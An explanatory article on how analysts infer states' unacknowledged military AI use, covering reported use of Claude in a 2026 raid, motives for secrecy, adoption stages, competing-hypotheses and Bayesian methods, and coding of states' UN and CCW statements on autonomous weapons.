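# How analysts infer military AI use that states do not acknowledge

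## What undeclared military AI is and why governments stay silent

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in drone video, proposing targets, summarising intelligence reports or steering a missile in the last seconds of its flight. Many states buy or build such software, but few tell the public which systems they have, and fewer still say in which operations they used them. Researchers, journalists and arms-control specialists therefore infer much of what they know from contracts, budgets, debris, leaks, company records and the wording of diplomatic statements.

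In early January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The next month, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two people with knowledge of the matter who said the military had used Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, during the operation itself and not only in preparing it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company could not comment on any specific operation. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) also declined to comment for Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'*.

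The silence ended on March 6, when Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, talked about the episode on a podcast. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael recalled worrying that the software might fail in "the next fight like this one", a remark that makes little sense unless the software had run in this one. In the remarks Ma quotes, he did not explain what it had done there.

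Undeclared use is military use of AI that the state has not publicly acknowledged, has denied, or has described only in terms too general to identify it. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and much undeclared use is probably lawful and some of it mundane. It applies to a particular use, not to a state or supplier. By February 2026, for example, the press had reported that Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified systems, but the undeclared use was its part in the raid, which nobody in government had acknowledged.

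Undeclared use differs from secrecy about technical detail. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that everyone knows the United States is building the B-21 bomber, yet a special access program, open only to people with specific permission, protects most information about it. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) makes the same distinction with a missile, noting that a navy can let rivals know it can hit ships at a given range while keeping the engineering data to itself. Similarly, a navy that announces automatic target recognition on that missile but withholds the error rates has still declared its use of AI. A ministry has not declared a particular use if it says only that it "uses AI to support decisions", because the phrase could cover software for ordering spare parts or choosing buildings to bomb.

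### Three kinds of military AI

Onboard autonomy is software that runs on the drone, missile or vehicle itself. It needs a processor and usually a camera, and parts of both can survive a crash. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Weapons also appear in public before they are used. Ukraine's military intelligence first spotted Russia's V2U attack drone at a "Tanker Day" event in Kazan in September 2024, nine months before it published its account of the drone's AI, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

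An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Much onboard software is less autonomous than this. Terminal guidance, for instance, steers a weapon automatically in the last part of its flight, often onto a target that a person has already chosen. These systems differ in human control, meaning the degree to which a person chooses or can stop a particular attack.

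States argue over these terms under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017, and its mandate for 2024 to 2026 is to formulate elements of a possible new instrument. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a dispute over how to define autonomous weapons. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the scope too far. A government may therefore truthfully deny having autonomous weapons under its own definition while operating a system that other states would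 call one.

Decision-support systems are software that analyses data and proposes targets, plans or priorities to people who then decide. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* cites as examples Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process imagery and intercepted communications for targeting, and the Maven Smart System, made by the American firm Palantir. Such software runs on servers and leaves nothing at the point of impact, so analysts have to look for people who worked with it and records of its funding.

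Armed forces use general-purpose models, the technology behind commercial chatbots, mostly for staff work. Pentagon officials said Claude was used in the 2026 war with Iran to summarise dense reports, organise logistics data and find gaps in supply chains, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Such use leaves traces in licences, terms of use and whatever the supplier can see. A person familiar with the matter told Fox News that Anthropic has visibility into both classified and unclassified usage.

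Staff work and targeting are not clearly separated. Ma reported that the military was still using Anthropic's Claude against Iran while AI helped its forces quickly identify potential targets. If that AI was Claude, a staff tool was serving as a decision-support system. Classification depends on the task the model performed, which Axios could not learn for the Venezuela raid.

### What states do disclose

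Most of what governments publish on military AI concerns principles. The Belfer Center study group compares the US Defense Department's five ethical principles (2020), NATO's six (2021), the United Kingdom's defence AI strategy (2022) and India's evaluation framework (2024). China's 2022 position paper at the United Nations makes only general statements about safety, control and the shared interests of humanity. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), its account of its own openness, lists its principles, a toolkit for responsible AI, testing software and guidelines for generative AI. These rules and tools are a poor guide to what the armed forces have fielded.

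Civilian agencies disclose more. American agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, in a public inventory that covers pilots and retired systems as well as active ones. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that the inventory does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department is exempt by law and wrote in its 2024 statement that it keeps an internal inventory instead. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that an early version of this internal inventory excluded classified activities and that the department had no overall plan for completing it. The department later supplied a roadmap, and GAO closed its related recommendation. The European Union's AI Act likewise exempts systems intended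 exclusively for military use. Freedom-of-information law can fill a little of the gap. For example, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence (2025) published its answer to a request about its use of AI.

In February 2025, the UN Secretary-General asked all member states for their views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025) reproduces replies from 31 states and the European Union, including China, Russia, Israel, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States is not on the list, but this does not prove it refused, because the UN promised to post late replies on its website. In his summary, the Secretary-General notes that "several States" mentioned current uses and their own efforts in fields such as surveillance, logistics and maintenance, but he does not name them. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military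 Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first UN meeting devoted to the subject, an "informal exchange" held in Geneva in June 2026.

None of these channels obliges a state to name a system or report an operation, so silence is normal. Treating silence alone as suspicious would mean suspecting every state.

### Why governments keep quiet

Some military capabilities work only as long as the adversary does not know about them. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy finds the flaw. But a capability can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that how states handle this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries depends on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. States tend to hide capabilities that are both unique and easy to counter, and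 to reveal those that lack either trait.

Their earlier essay has the clearest examples. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems. Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying. This disclosure was less risky because others had similar listening equipment and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the expensive changes needed to prevent further interception. States can also reveal a capability but hide how it works. With stealth aircraft, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them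 false information about how.

The main evidence in *Conceal or Reveal?* is an extended case study of Cold War submarine hunting, so applying the theory to AI is an extrapolation, and it seems to fit unevenly. If a drone homes on the shapes of vehicles, an enemy who learns this can try nets or decoys, which favours concealment. Concealment also helps targeting software that relies on phone records, since people can change phones. But much military AI runs on commercial parts and published methods, and a state loses less by showing what a rival could build for itself. Another complication is that the technology may spread, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised in the same journal in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, and software is easy to copy. War also shifts the balance towards secrecy, and several of the armed forces in question are at war.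 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, stated the American policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Declaring a system also invites questions about its legality. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, already implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States regards human control and judgement as useful guidance, not an existing legal requirement. In September 2025, 42 CCW members said they were ready to move towards negotiations on a new instrument. A government that described one of its weapons in detail at this stage would give other delegations an example to argue about and perhaps prohibit. Bruun and colleagues attribute the disputes over definitions to states having a stake in which weapons a future instrument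 would leave out.

That is decent evidence that governments care about the scope of the rules, but weak evidence that any one of them hides a weapon for that reason, which officials have little reason to admit. According to Gizmodo, Russian authorities have not acknowledged the Zaporizhzhia strike. Either a wish to avoid legal scrutiny or a reluctance to discuss civilian deaths would explain their silence.

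Suppliers' conditions give governments another motive for silence. Anthropic refuses to let customers use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and its general usage policy is stricter. Once a government acknowledges a use, the company, its employees and the press can judge whether it breaks those conditions. The Pentagon plainly disliked that prospect. A senior official complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, and took the question as a sign that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department or with its partner Palantir. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no supplier could object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). In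 March the department declared that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Fortune, 2026).

None of this proves that the department stayed silent about the raid because of the supplier's terms. It does show that a dispute over those terms brought a use of AI into the open. The more useful lesson for analysts may be that officials and executives talk to reporters when they are fighting each other.

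Sometimes a defence ministry does not itself know where its systems use AI. After Hegseth banned Anthropic's products from defence contracts, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on July 9, 2026, telling them to find every use of those products in their systems, report back by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explained that this was hard because software companies subcontract to and partner with one another, so the person using an application may not know that it depends on Anthropic's model. Since the laboratory had to ask its contractors where the model was used, it could not have published a complete list even if it had wanted to. Michael's "whoa moment", when the Pentagon's leadership grasped how far it depended on one company, also suggests incomplete knowledge, although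 the leaders were startled by the dependence rather than by the presence of the software.

Secrecy inside government makes this worse. Green and Long wrote that very few officials have a full view of their own side's secret programs. Even players in classified war games may have to take on trust some capabilities, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". A diplomat who denies that a system exists may never have had access to it.

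### Claiming more than one has

Analysts who suspect states of hiding military AI can easily become too ready to believe boasts about it. A 2024 study of defence AI in 25 countries, coordinated by the Hamburg-based Defence AI Observatory, found that armed forces were using AI mainly to process data, and almost everywhere as an aid to people. In Science|Business' *Militaries are still waiting for the AI revolution* (2024), Heiko Borchert, the observatory's co-director, compared the hype to a soufflé that collapses when someone pokes it. The field moves quickly, and the Zaporizhzhia drone is one reason not to rely on that two-year-old finding today. Claims about military AI are probably still often exaggerated, though.

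Some of the ambiguity is only loose vocabulary. Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy, and its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A press release about autonomous drones may therefore describe a remotely piloted aircraft with a navigation aid. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine vision were not yet fully AI-enabled, because they could not tell targets apart without human help.

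Some of this silence is deliberate. Holmes, drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, notes that Soviet shipbuilders crowded missiles and antennae onto the decks of their warships, where visitors could see them. American ships were better but looked weak beside them because their missiles were hidden inside the hull. States also disclose selectively so that rivals spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken sees this practice in Chinese and Russian announcements.

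*Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed in 2026 that, two years earlier near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers with no human in the loop. Firms have products to sell, so this could be a belated admission of an undeclared use, an advertisement, or easily both.

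## Turning the suspicion into a question that evidence can answer

The answer to "Does this state use military AI?" is yes for almost every state with a modern army. A yes could mean that a clerk runs a foreign manual through a translation program or that a missile picks its own target. It is hard to imagine a contract, photograph or leak that would count against that answer, and an analyst who confirms it learns almost nothing.

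A usable claim specifies what the software does, the stage of adoption, the unit or weapon, and the period. "Russia uses AI drones" might become "by June 2025 Russian units in Ukraine were flying V2U drones in combat with software that recognised targets without an operator". Evidence could disprove this version, for example by showing that the drones were still on trial that month or that the software only steered them.

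The claim that AI was used in the Venezuela raid is vague. The public evidence covers the stage (use in an operation), the software (Claude) and the period (January 2026), but not the function, so it does not show that AI chose targets in Caracas.

A more specific claim is less likely to be true, because every added detail must also be true. An analyst may be nearly certain that an army has bought image-recognition software and still doubt that any of its soldiers have used it in combat. Two experts who seem to disagree about a country are often judging the likelihood of different claims.

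### Six stages of adoption

Each stage tends to leave its own traces, and different people hold them.

| Stage | Traces it normally leaves | Who holds them | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest: officials want the function | Strategies, speeches, officers' articles, questions to industry | Ministries, military journals, diplomatic archives | Whether anyone will pay for it |
| Research: someone is developing it for military ends | Papers, patents, grants, job advertisements | Universities, patent offices, funding bodies, companies | Whether the armed forces want the result |
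| Purchase: the state has contracted for it | Tenders, award notices, budget lines, company accounts | Procurement sites, parliaments, company registers | Whether it arrived and worked |
| Testing: military staff are trying it out | Exercise reports, range closures, demonstrations, audits | Military news services, local press, auditors | Whether it passed |
| Fielding: ordinary units have it as regular equipment | Training courses, manuals, repair contracts, licence renewals, soldiers' photographs | Training schools, suppliers, social media | Whether crews switch the function on |
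| Use in operations: people relied on it in a real mission | Wreckage, strike footage, captured devices, witnesses, leaks | The adversary, field investigators, journalists, courts | What the software did and who approved the attack |

Documents from the early stages are easier to find because they have to reach outsiders. Companies must see a tender, for example, before they can bid on it. A tender shows what a military wants to acquire, so researchers who read Chinese military tenders learn mainly what units hoped to buy. Better evidence that a system has been fielded usually comes from routine records, such as a repair contract or a conscript's training timetable, because militaries don't train whole brigades on prototypes.

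Armed forces do not always pass through the stages in order. If the Ukrainian manufacturer's account of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut is true, those drones killed people before the military was routinely issuing them. An ally can donate a system, so the force that uses it never buys it. Software can also arrive inside another firm's product, which is the problem that prompted the Air Force Research Laboratory's letter to its contractors. A missing contract therefore weakens the claim that a force has fielded a system, but does not refute it.

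A unit may own a weapon for years before a software update adds the function in question, and the weapon looks the same in photographs before and after the update.

### Writing down the rivals first

Most analysts pick the explanation they already suspect and check whether the facts support it. Heuer (1999) set out an alternative in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He explains that the usual habit fails because much of the evidence that fits a favourite explanation fits its rivals equally well, and an analyst who never wrote the rivals down will not notice.

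For a suspected military AI system, four hypotheses cover most cases:

- Ordinary automation. The system follows fixed rules, like an autopilot flying to coordinates or a heat sensor that sets off an alarm.
- AI under test. The system contains trained software, but only developers or trial units operate it.
- AI in use with human approval. Ordinary units have it, and a person chooses or confirms each target.
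- AI selecting targets alone. Ordinary units have it, and it attacks without further human intervention.

Analysts should settle the boundaries between the hypotheses before reports arrive. A weapon that selects its own targets during a combat trial, for example, could fall under the second or the fourth. Terminal guidance onto a target that a soldier picked belongs under human approval. If the evidence consists largely of a state's own boasts, analysts should add a fifth hypothesis, that the system does not exist or does not work.

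Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has eight steps. The analyst lists the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then the evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions and the absence of things that ought to be visible. The analyst then makes a grid with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, works along each row judging how well that item fits each hypothesis, and removes the items that fit them all. The analyst then reads down the columns and tries to refute each hypothesis. The last three steps are to check how far the result depends on a few items, to report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and to name future observations that would change the judgement.

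Take an invented case. A state installs gun turrets along its border and describes them only as "intelligent".

| Evidence | Ordinary automation | AI under test | AI with human approval | AI selecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry calls the turrets "intelligent" | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The army bought labelled images of people and vehicles for the turrets | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
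| A border brigade trains conscripts on the recognition software | Against | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Course notes require the gunner to press a key before each burst | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |

The ministry's adjective doesn't help the analyst choose between the hypotheses, because it would appear whichever one were true. Human approval fits the evidence best, and nothing counts against it. But its lead over the most alarming hypothesis depends entirely on the key. If the turret also has an automatic mode that the course notes omit, the last row no longer favors human approval and the two hypotheses tie. The analyst can next look for a manual or a clear photograph of the control panel.

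Heuer separates hypotheses that evidence has disproved from those that merely lack proof. His example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. The American intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test soon, but that was no reason to rule out a test if India was hiding its preparations. Heuer wanted analysts to ask, before writing "there is no evidence that", whether they could realistically expect to see any. They may be able to expect it for a drone that hundreds of soldiers have shot down, but usually not for targeting software on a server in a guarded building, so a lack of public evidence is little reason to think such software is not in use.

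### Does the method improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies adopted ACH well before anyone had tested it thoroughly. A 2004 American law, passed after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, required structured techniques of this sort in intelligence work, according to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*.

In the most useful experiment, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle with a known answer. As they report in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, they trained a random half in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and let the others work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve traits were within it, such as speaking a certain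 language. The most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose it, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer, which is no real difference.

Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. Without those shares, the same arithmetic makes the Acanda seem the most likely tribe, at about 36%, although only one person in twenty is Acanda. An analyst of military AI would make the equivalent mistake by concluding from many suggestive details that a state has fielded a system, without considering how few states have one.

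Mandel and colleagues analysed further answers from these analysts and found one clear benefit of ACH, which was that its users were much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings correlated on average at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. Yet their probability estimates were no more accurate, and possibly a little less so.

The scoring rule may explain part of this. ACH, as agencies now teach it, adds up only the evidence against each hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis fits four pieces of evidence very well and conflicts badly with a fifth. Another is neutral on three, fits one and conflicts mildly with the fifth. The second wins, even though only one piece of evidence supports it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan disproves "all swans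 are white", but a single contrary fact rarely disproves a claim about one country's weapons programme. In practice, only 5 of the 25 analysts followed the rule and relied on contrary evidence alone.

A defender of ACH could reply that real intelligence never comes as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer material, including informants of varying reliability and words such as "likely". The probability judgments of those who used ACH were no more consistent than those of the other participants. The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy, and few if any of the participants were professional analysts. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, also found no significant effect of ACH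 among 159 mock expert witnesses. Their comparison group was already following a German standard that requires experts to weigh alternative hypotheses, so the study tested ACH's grid more than the idea of weighing alternatives. They also cite earlier studies in which ACH reduced bias among laypeople.

Participants in both the British and Canadian puzzles received the complete list of hypotheses. Outside the laboratory, analysts often go wrong because the true explanation never occurs to them, so it is missing from their list. The tests are therefore good reason to distrust ACH's scoring, but weaker reason to stop writing down rival hypotheses. It seems sensible to keep listing hypotheses and asking which evidence separates them, but to replace the tally with probabilities.

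### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. In the CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* the rule has three letters:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds, before the new evidence, and R is the revised odds. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

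Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has fielded a certain targeting system, which is odds of 1 to 4. A tender then appears for equipment the system would need. The analyst judges that such a tender would appear with probability 0.6 if the state had fielded the system and 0.3 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds double to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. On these estimates, the state still probably has not fielded the system, because the initial probability was low and the tender had a 30% chance of appearing anyway.

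The absence of a tender is also evidence. Its probability is 0.4 if the state fielded the system and 0.7 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.57 and the probability that the state fielded the system falls from 20% to 12.5%.

Analysts most often skip the second figure in the ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. If armies without the system issued such tenders half the time, the ratio would be 1.2 and the resulting probability 23%. If they did so one time in ten, the ratio would be 6 and the probability 60%. Analysts can only estimate that figure by looking at states that have not fielded the system, which is tedious and doesn't produce a story to report.

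The analyst applies a second piece of evidence to the revised odds. A ratio of 3 would raise the 33% to 60%, provided that the new item does not simply repeat the old one. With several hypotheses, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each by the probability of the evidence under it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This procedure gives the correct answer to the tribe puzzle.

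The CIA has experimented with Bayes' rule on real problems. Its *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes replaying past crises with only the evidence available before the outcome, to see how the odds of an attack would have moved. In the CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, analysts who applied the method to the Middle East found the results less satisfying than those of their two other studies and recorded reservations about it. Replaying past cases would suit military AI well, because once a government acknowledges a use it had kept quiet about, an analyst can return to the earlier evidence and check whether the ratios assigned at the time were sound.

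People can learn to reason this way. In Mandel (2015), *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, brief instruction brought 43 analysts' probability estimates closer to Bayes' rule. Mandel tested them immediately afterwards, so the result does not show how long the improvement lasts.

### Choosing a prior and seeing how much it matters

The best starting point for an estimate such as 20% is a count of comparable cases. The analyst picks states that resemble the one in question in ways that affect adoption, such as whether they are at war, what their industry can build and who sells to them, then counts how many had fielded that function by that date. If two of ten had, the estimate starts at 20%.

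The prior should depend on what the AI does as much as on the country. The Defence AI Observatory found that armed forces used AI mainly to process data, so the prior should be much higher for software that sorts drone video than for a weapon that selects targets on its own. The prior should also depend on the date, because adoption is rising and a count from 2024 is probably too low for late 2026.

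A count this small gives only a rough estimate, since two cases in ten are statistically compatible with a true share anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Concealment also lowers the count, because the comparison states keep secrets too. If only about half of all fielding becomes public, two known cases suggest four real ones, and the prior should be nearer 40%.

Analysts who rely on memory instead of a count tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, a shortcut described in Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. Ukraine is the war that comes to mind first, and it is a poor guide to an army at peace. The same chapter notes that working through an unlikely scenario usually leads analysts to take it a little more seriously. Analysts who have just worked through "AI selecting targets alone" should expect that effect, which is a reason to write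 the prior down beforehand.

The prior must also exclude any evidence that will later be used to update it. If the tender first made the analyst suspicious, and that suspicion produced the 20%, then multiplying by the tender's likelihood ratio counts the tender twice.

| Prior probability | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
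| 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% |

If a tender has a likelihood ratio of 2, two analysts who start at 10% and 40% end up on opposite sides of even odds after reading it. They disagree because their priors differ, and more tenders of the same quality will settle the disagreement slowly, if at all. A ratio of 10 puts both analysts above 50%, though they still differ by 34 points. When the conclusion depends on which reasonable prior an analyst starts from, a range of probabilities is more honest than a single figure.

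Averaging several people's estimates also tends to be more accurate than relying on one. When Mandel and colleagues asked their 50 analysts for the probability of each tribe, the four figures totaled an average of 177% among ACH users and 154% among the others. Rescaling each person's figures to total 100% and then averaging across everyone cut the average error by 61%. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error, so part of the improvement is arithmetic, but only the analysts' averages ranked the tribes more accurately. Most of the gain from averaging came from adding a second and third person, so one or two colleagues who set their own priors before comparing notes are probably enough.

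## Reading what states say at the United Nations and in Geneva

Diplomats' statements on record are the cheapest evidence about a state's plans for military AI. The documents are free, mostly available in English, and go back to 2014, when CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons. They are mainly evidence of interest, the first stage of adoption. Diplomats also write them to influence a negotiation, so a working paper is weak evidence that a weapon has reached ordinary units.

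### Where the statements are

The UN's disarmament office has an online library with many of the working papers and speeches from CCW delegations. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has a similar archive. The programme's staff and volunteers also write up the debates, which helps when a delegate spoke without handing in a text. One issue of its *CCW Report* presents a Chinese and a Belgian definition of autonomous weapons from the same discussion.

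General Assembly votes cover more countries but give less information. Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out* (2024) records 152 votes for the first resolution on the subject, in 2023. The campaign's headline for the October 2026 vote was *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month earlier, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 130 states backing a binding treaty, so at least 33 of the 163 voted yes without having backed one. Some delegations explain their reasons in a short speech, called an explanation of vote, which is usually more useful to an analyst than the vote itself.

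The 2023 resolution also required the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), is 179 pages long and covers 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, according to Klare and Liang's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024). Its summary attributes opinions to "several States", so an analyst has to read the annex to learn which ones. The 2025 report on AI in the military domain is more useful on targeting software and logistics, which the talks on autonomous weapons mostly omit.

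Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, keeps a database of national positions, and the campaign's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024) summarises the 2024 replies state by state. Both are good indexes, but the people who maintain them want a treaty, and they mainly record whether a government supports one, not what its army has.

### Turning speeches into a table

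An analyst can make these documents comparable by giving each combination of state, year and issue its own row and copying in the exact words. Each row should also include the original language and whether the state spoke alone. In 2024, for example, 22 countries, including Cuba and Spain, sent the Secretary-General a joint text. An analyst can learn little about either country's own position from wording that both accepted.

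Analysts can first code how a state defines an autonomous weapon, including which functions the weapon must perform by itself and which weapons the definition excludes. They can then code what the state says about human control. A government may treat human control as a legal duty or as good policy, or it may reject the phrase. South Korea, for instance, wrote in 2024 that a degree of human involvement "is not necessarily a requirement" for obeying the law of war, and that this depends on the case.

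Analysts also record refusals. In its 2024 submission, Russia called a universal mechanism for legal reviews of new weapons futile. It added that the treaty article requiring such reviews does not oblige states to publish the results. That is correct, and analysts can't expect Russia to publish any reviews.

Omissions are the hardest to code, because a coder can find an unlimited number of them. In their 2024 submissions, Israel, China, Russia and South Korea named no autonomous weapon of their own, while the United States named several. Because omissions are so common, one should count as evidence only when a state stops mentioning something it used to mention, or skips a question that most comparable states answered.

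The analyst then looks for changes in each state's rows, and afterwards compares the rows with the weapons the state is known to be developing, buying or using. A second person should compile the list of weapons without having seen the codes. Otherwise, someone who knows about a new drone is likely to read hints of it into the state's speeches.

### China's five characteristics

China's rows show why the definition column matters most. They come from *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in 2016, later Chinese papers, and the 2024 submission.

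| Year | What China counted as the problem | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Autonomous weapons in general, with no agreed definition | A treaty modelled on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers |
| 2018 | Weapons with five characteristics | Discussion of a ban on that class |
| 2022 | "Unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with the same five characteristics | A ban on those, and national rules for "acceptable" ones |
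| 2024 | The same split | Agreement on definitions first, then negotiation, by consensus and inside the CCW |

China defines lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics: lethality, no human control at any point in a task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and "evolution", meaning that the device learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Lawfare described the 2018 version of this definition as very narrow, with many exclusions.

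The case for a ban in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is narrow because it covers only weapons with all five characteristics. A weapon with an abort button is excluded, and so is one whose software stays fixed after it leaves the factory, because it cannot evolve. The fourth characteristic requires a machine that kills regardless of conditions and targets. Existing law already forbids such a machine, and few generals would want one near their own troops. The paper adds that the list is not exhaustive, but adding characteristics would make the category even narrower. It is hard to think of any weapon, Chinese or foreign, that clearly belongs in it.

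"Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous if they always stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Some weapons fit neither class, such as a drone that attacks only tanks and carries on when jamming cuts its radio link. It is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it is not unacceptable either, since it discriminates between targets and learns nothing in flight. Many modern attack drones would have to work this way to be useful in Ukraine, and China does not say in its papers what should happen to them.

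Although the list stayed nearly the same between 2018 and 2022, China went from not counting a weapon that its operator could switch off as a lethal autonomous weapon to counting it as an autonomous weapon of a permitted kind. An analyst might conclude that Beijing had by then acquired something it wished to protect, but diplomacy explains the change just as well. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, and the idea was gaining support in Geneva.

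China is also the clearest example of a state that supports a treaty while building weapons that the treaty might be expected to cover. *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) lists the CH-901, CM-501 and WS-43, three Chinese loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and crash into a target. All three can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. These reports do not show that the drones attack without a person's approval. Even if they did, an abort command would keep them outside the class of weapons China proposes to ban.

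### What other governments leave in and out

In the United Nations report, Russia defines lethal autonomous weapons as "fully autonomous uncrewed technical weapons, other than ammunition" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. The ordinary Russian term for a loitering munition contains the word for ammunition, so Russia could argue that the exception covers drones like the V2U, which destroys itself on its target. The exception may also have an innocent purpose, simply keeping mines and homing torpedoes, which navies have used for generations, out of the debate about autonomous weapons.

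Russia accepts that people should have control but defines control loosely. It says either a human operator or "an upper-level control system", which could be another computer, should be able to intervene. It also counts realistic testing and limits on a weapon's types of target or hours of operation as control. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as having no legal bearing, and leaves the specific methods of control to each state.

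In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States preferred to identify characteristics of such weapons rather than negotiate a definition. By 2024 it was telling the Secretary-General that states had used weapons that select and engage targets for decades "without legal controversy", citing the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and missiles that find their target after launch. It does not use the term "meaningful human control" in its own policy. A Defense Department directive first issued in 2012 instead requires that personnel can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard Washington has described as deliberately flexible. The American government opposes a ban partly by pointing to autonomous weapons that it openly owns, so a state's opposition to a treaty does not by itself show that it is hiding such weapons.

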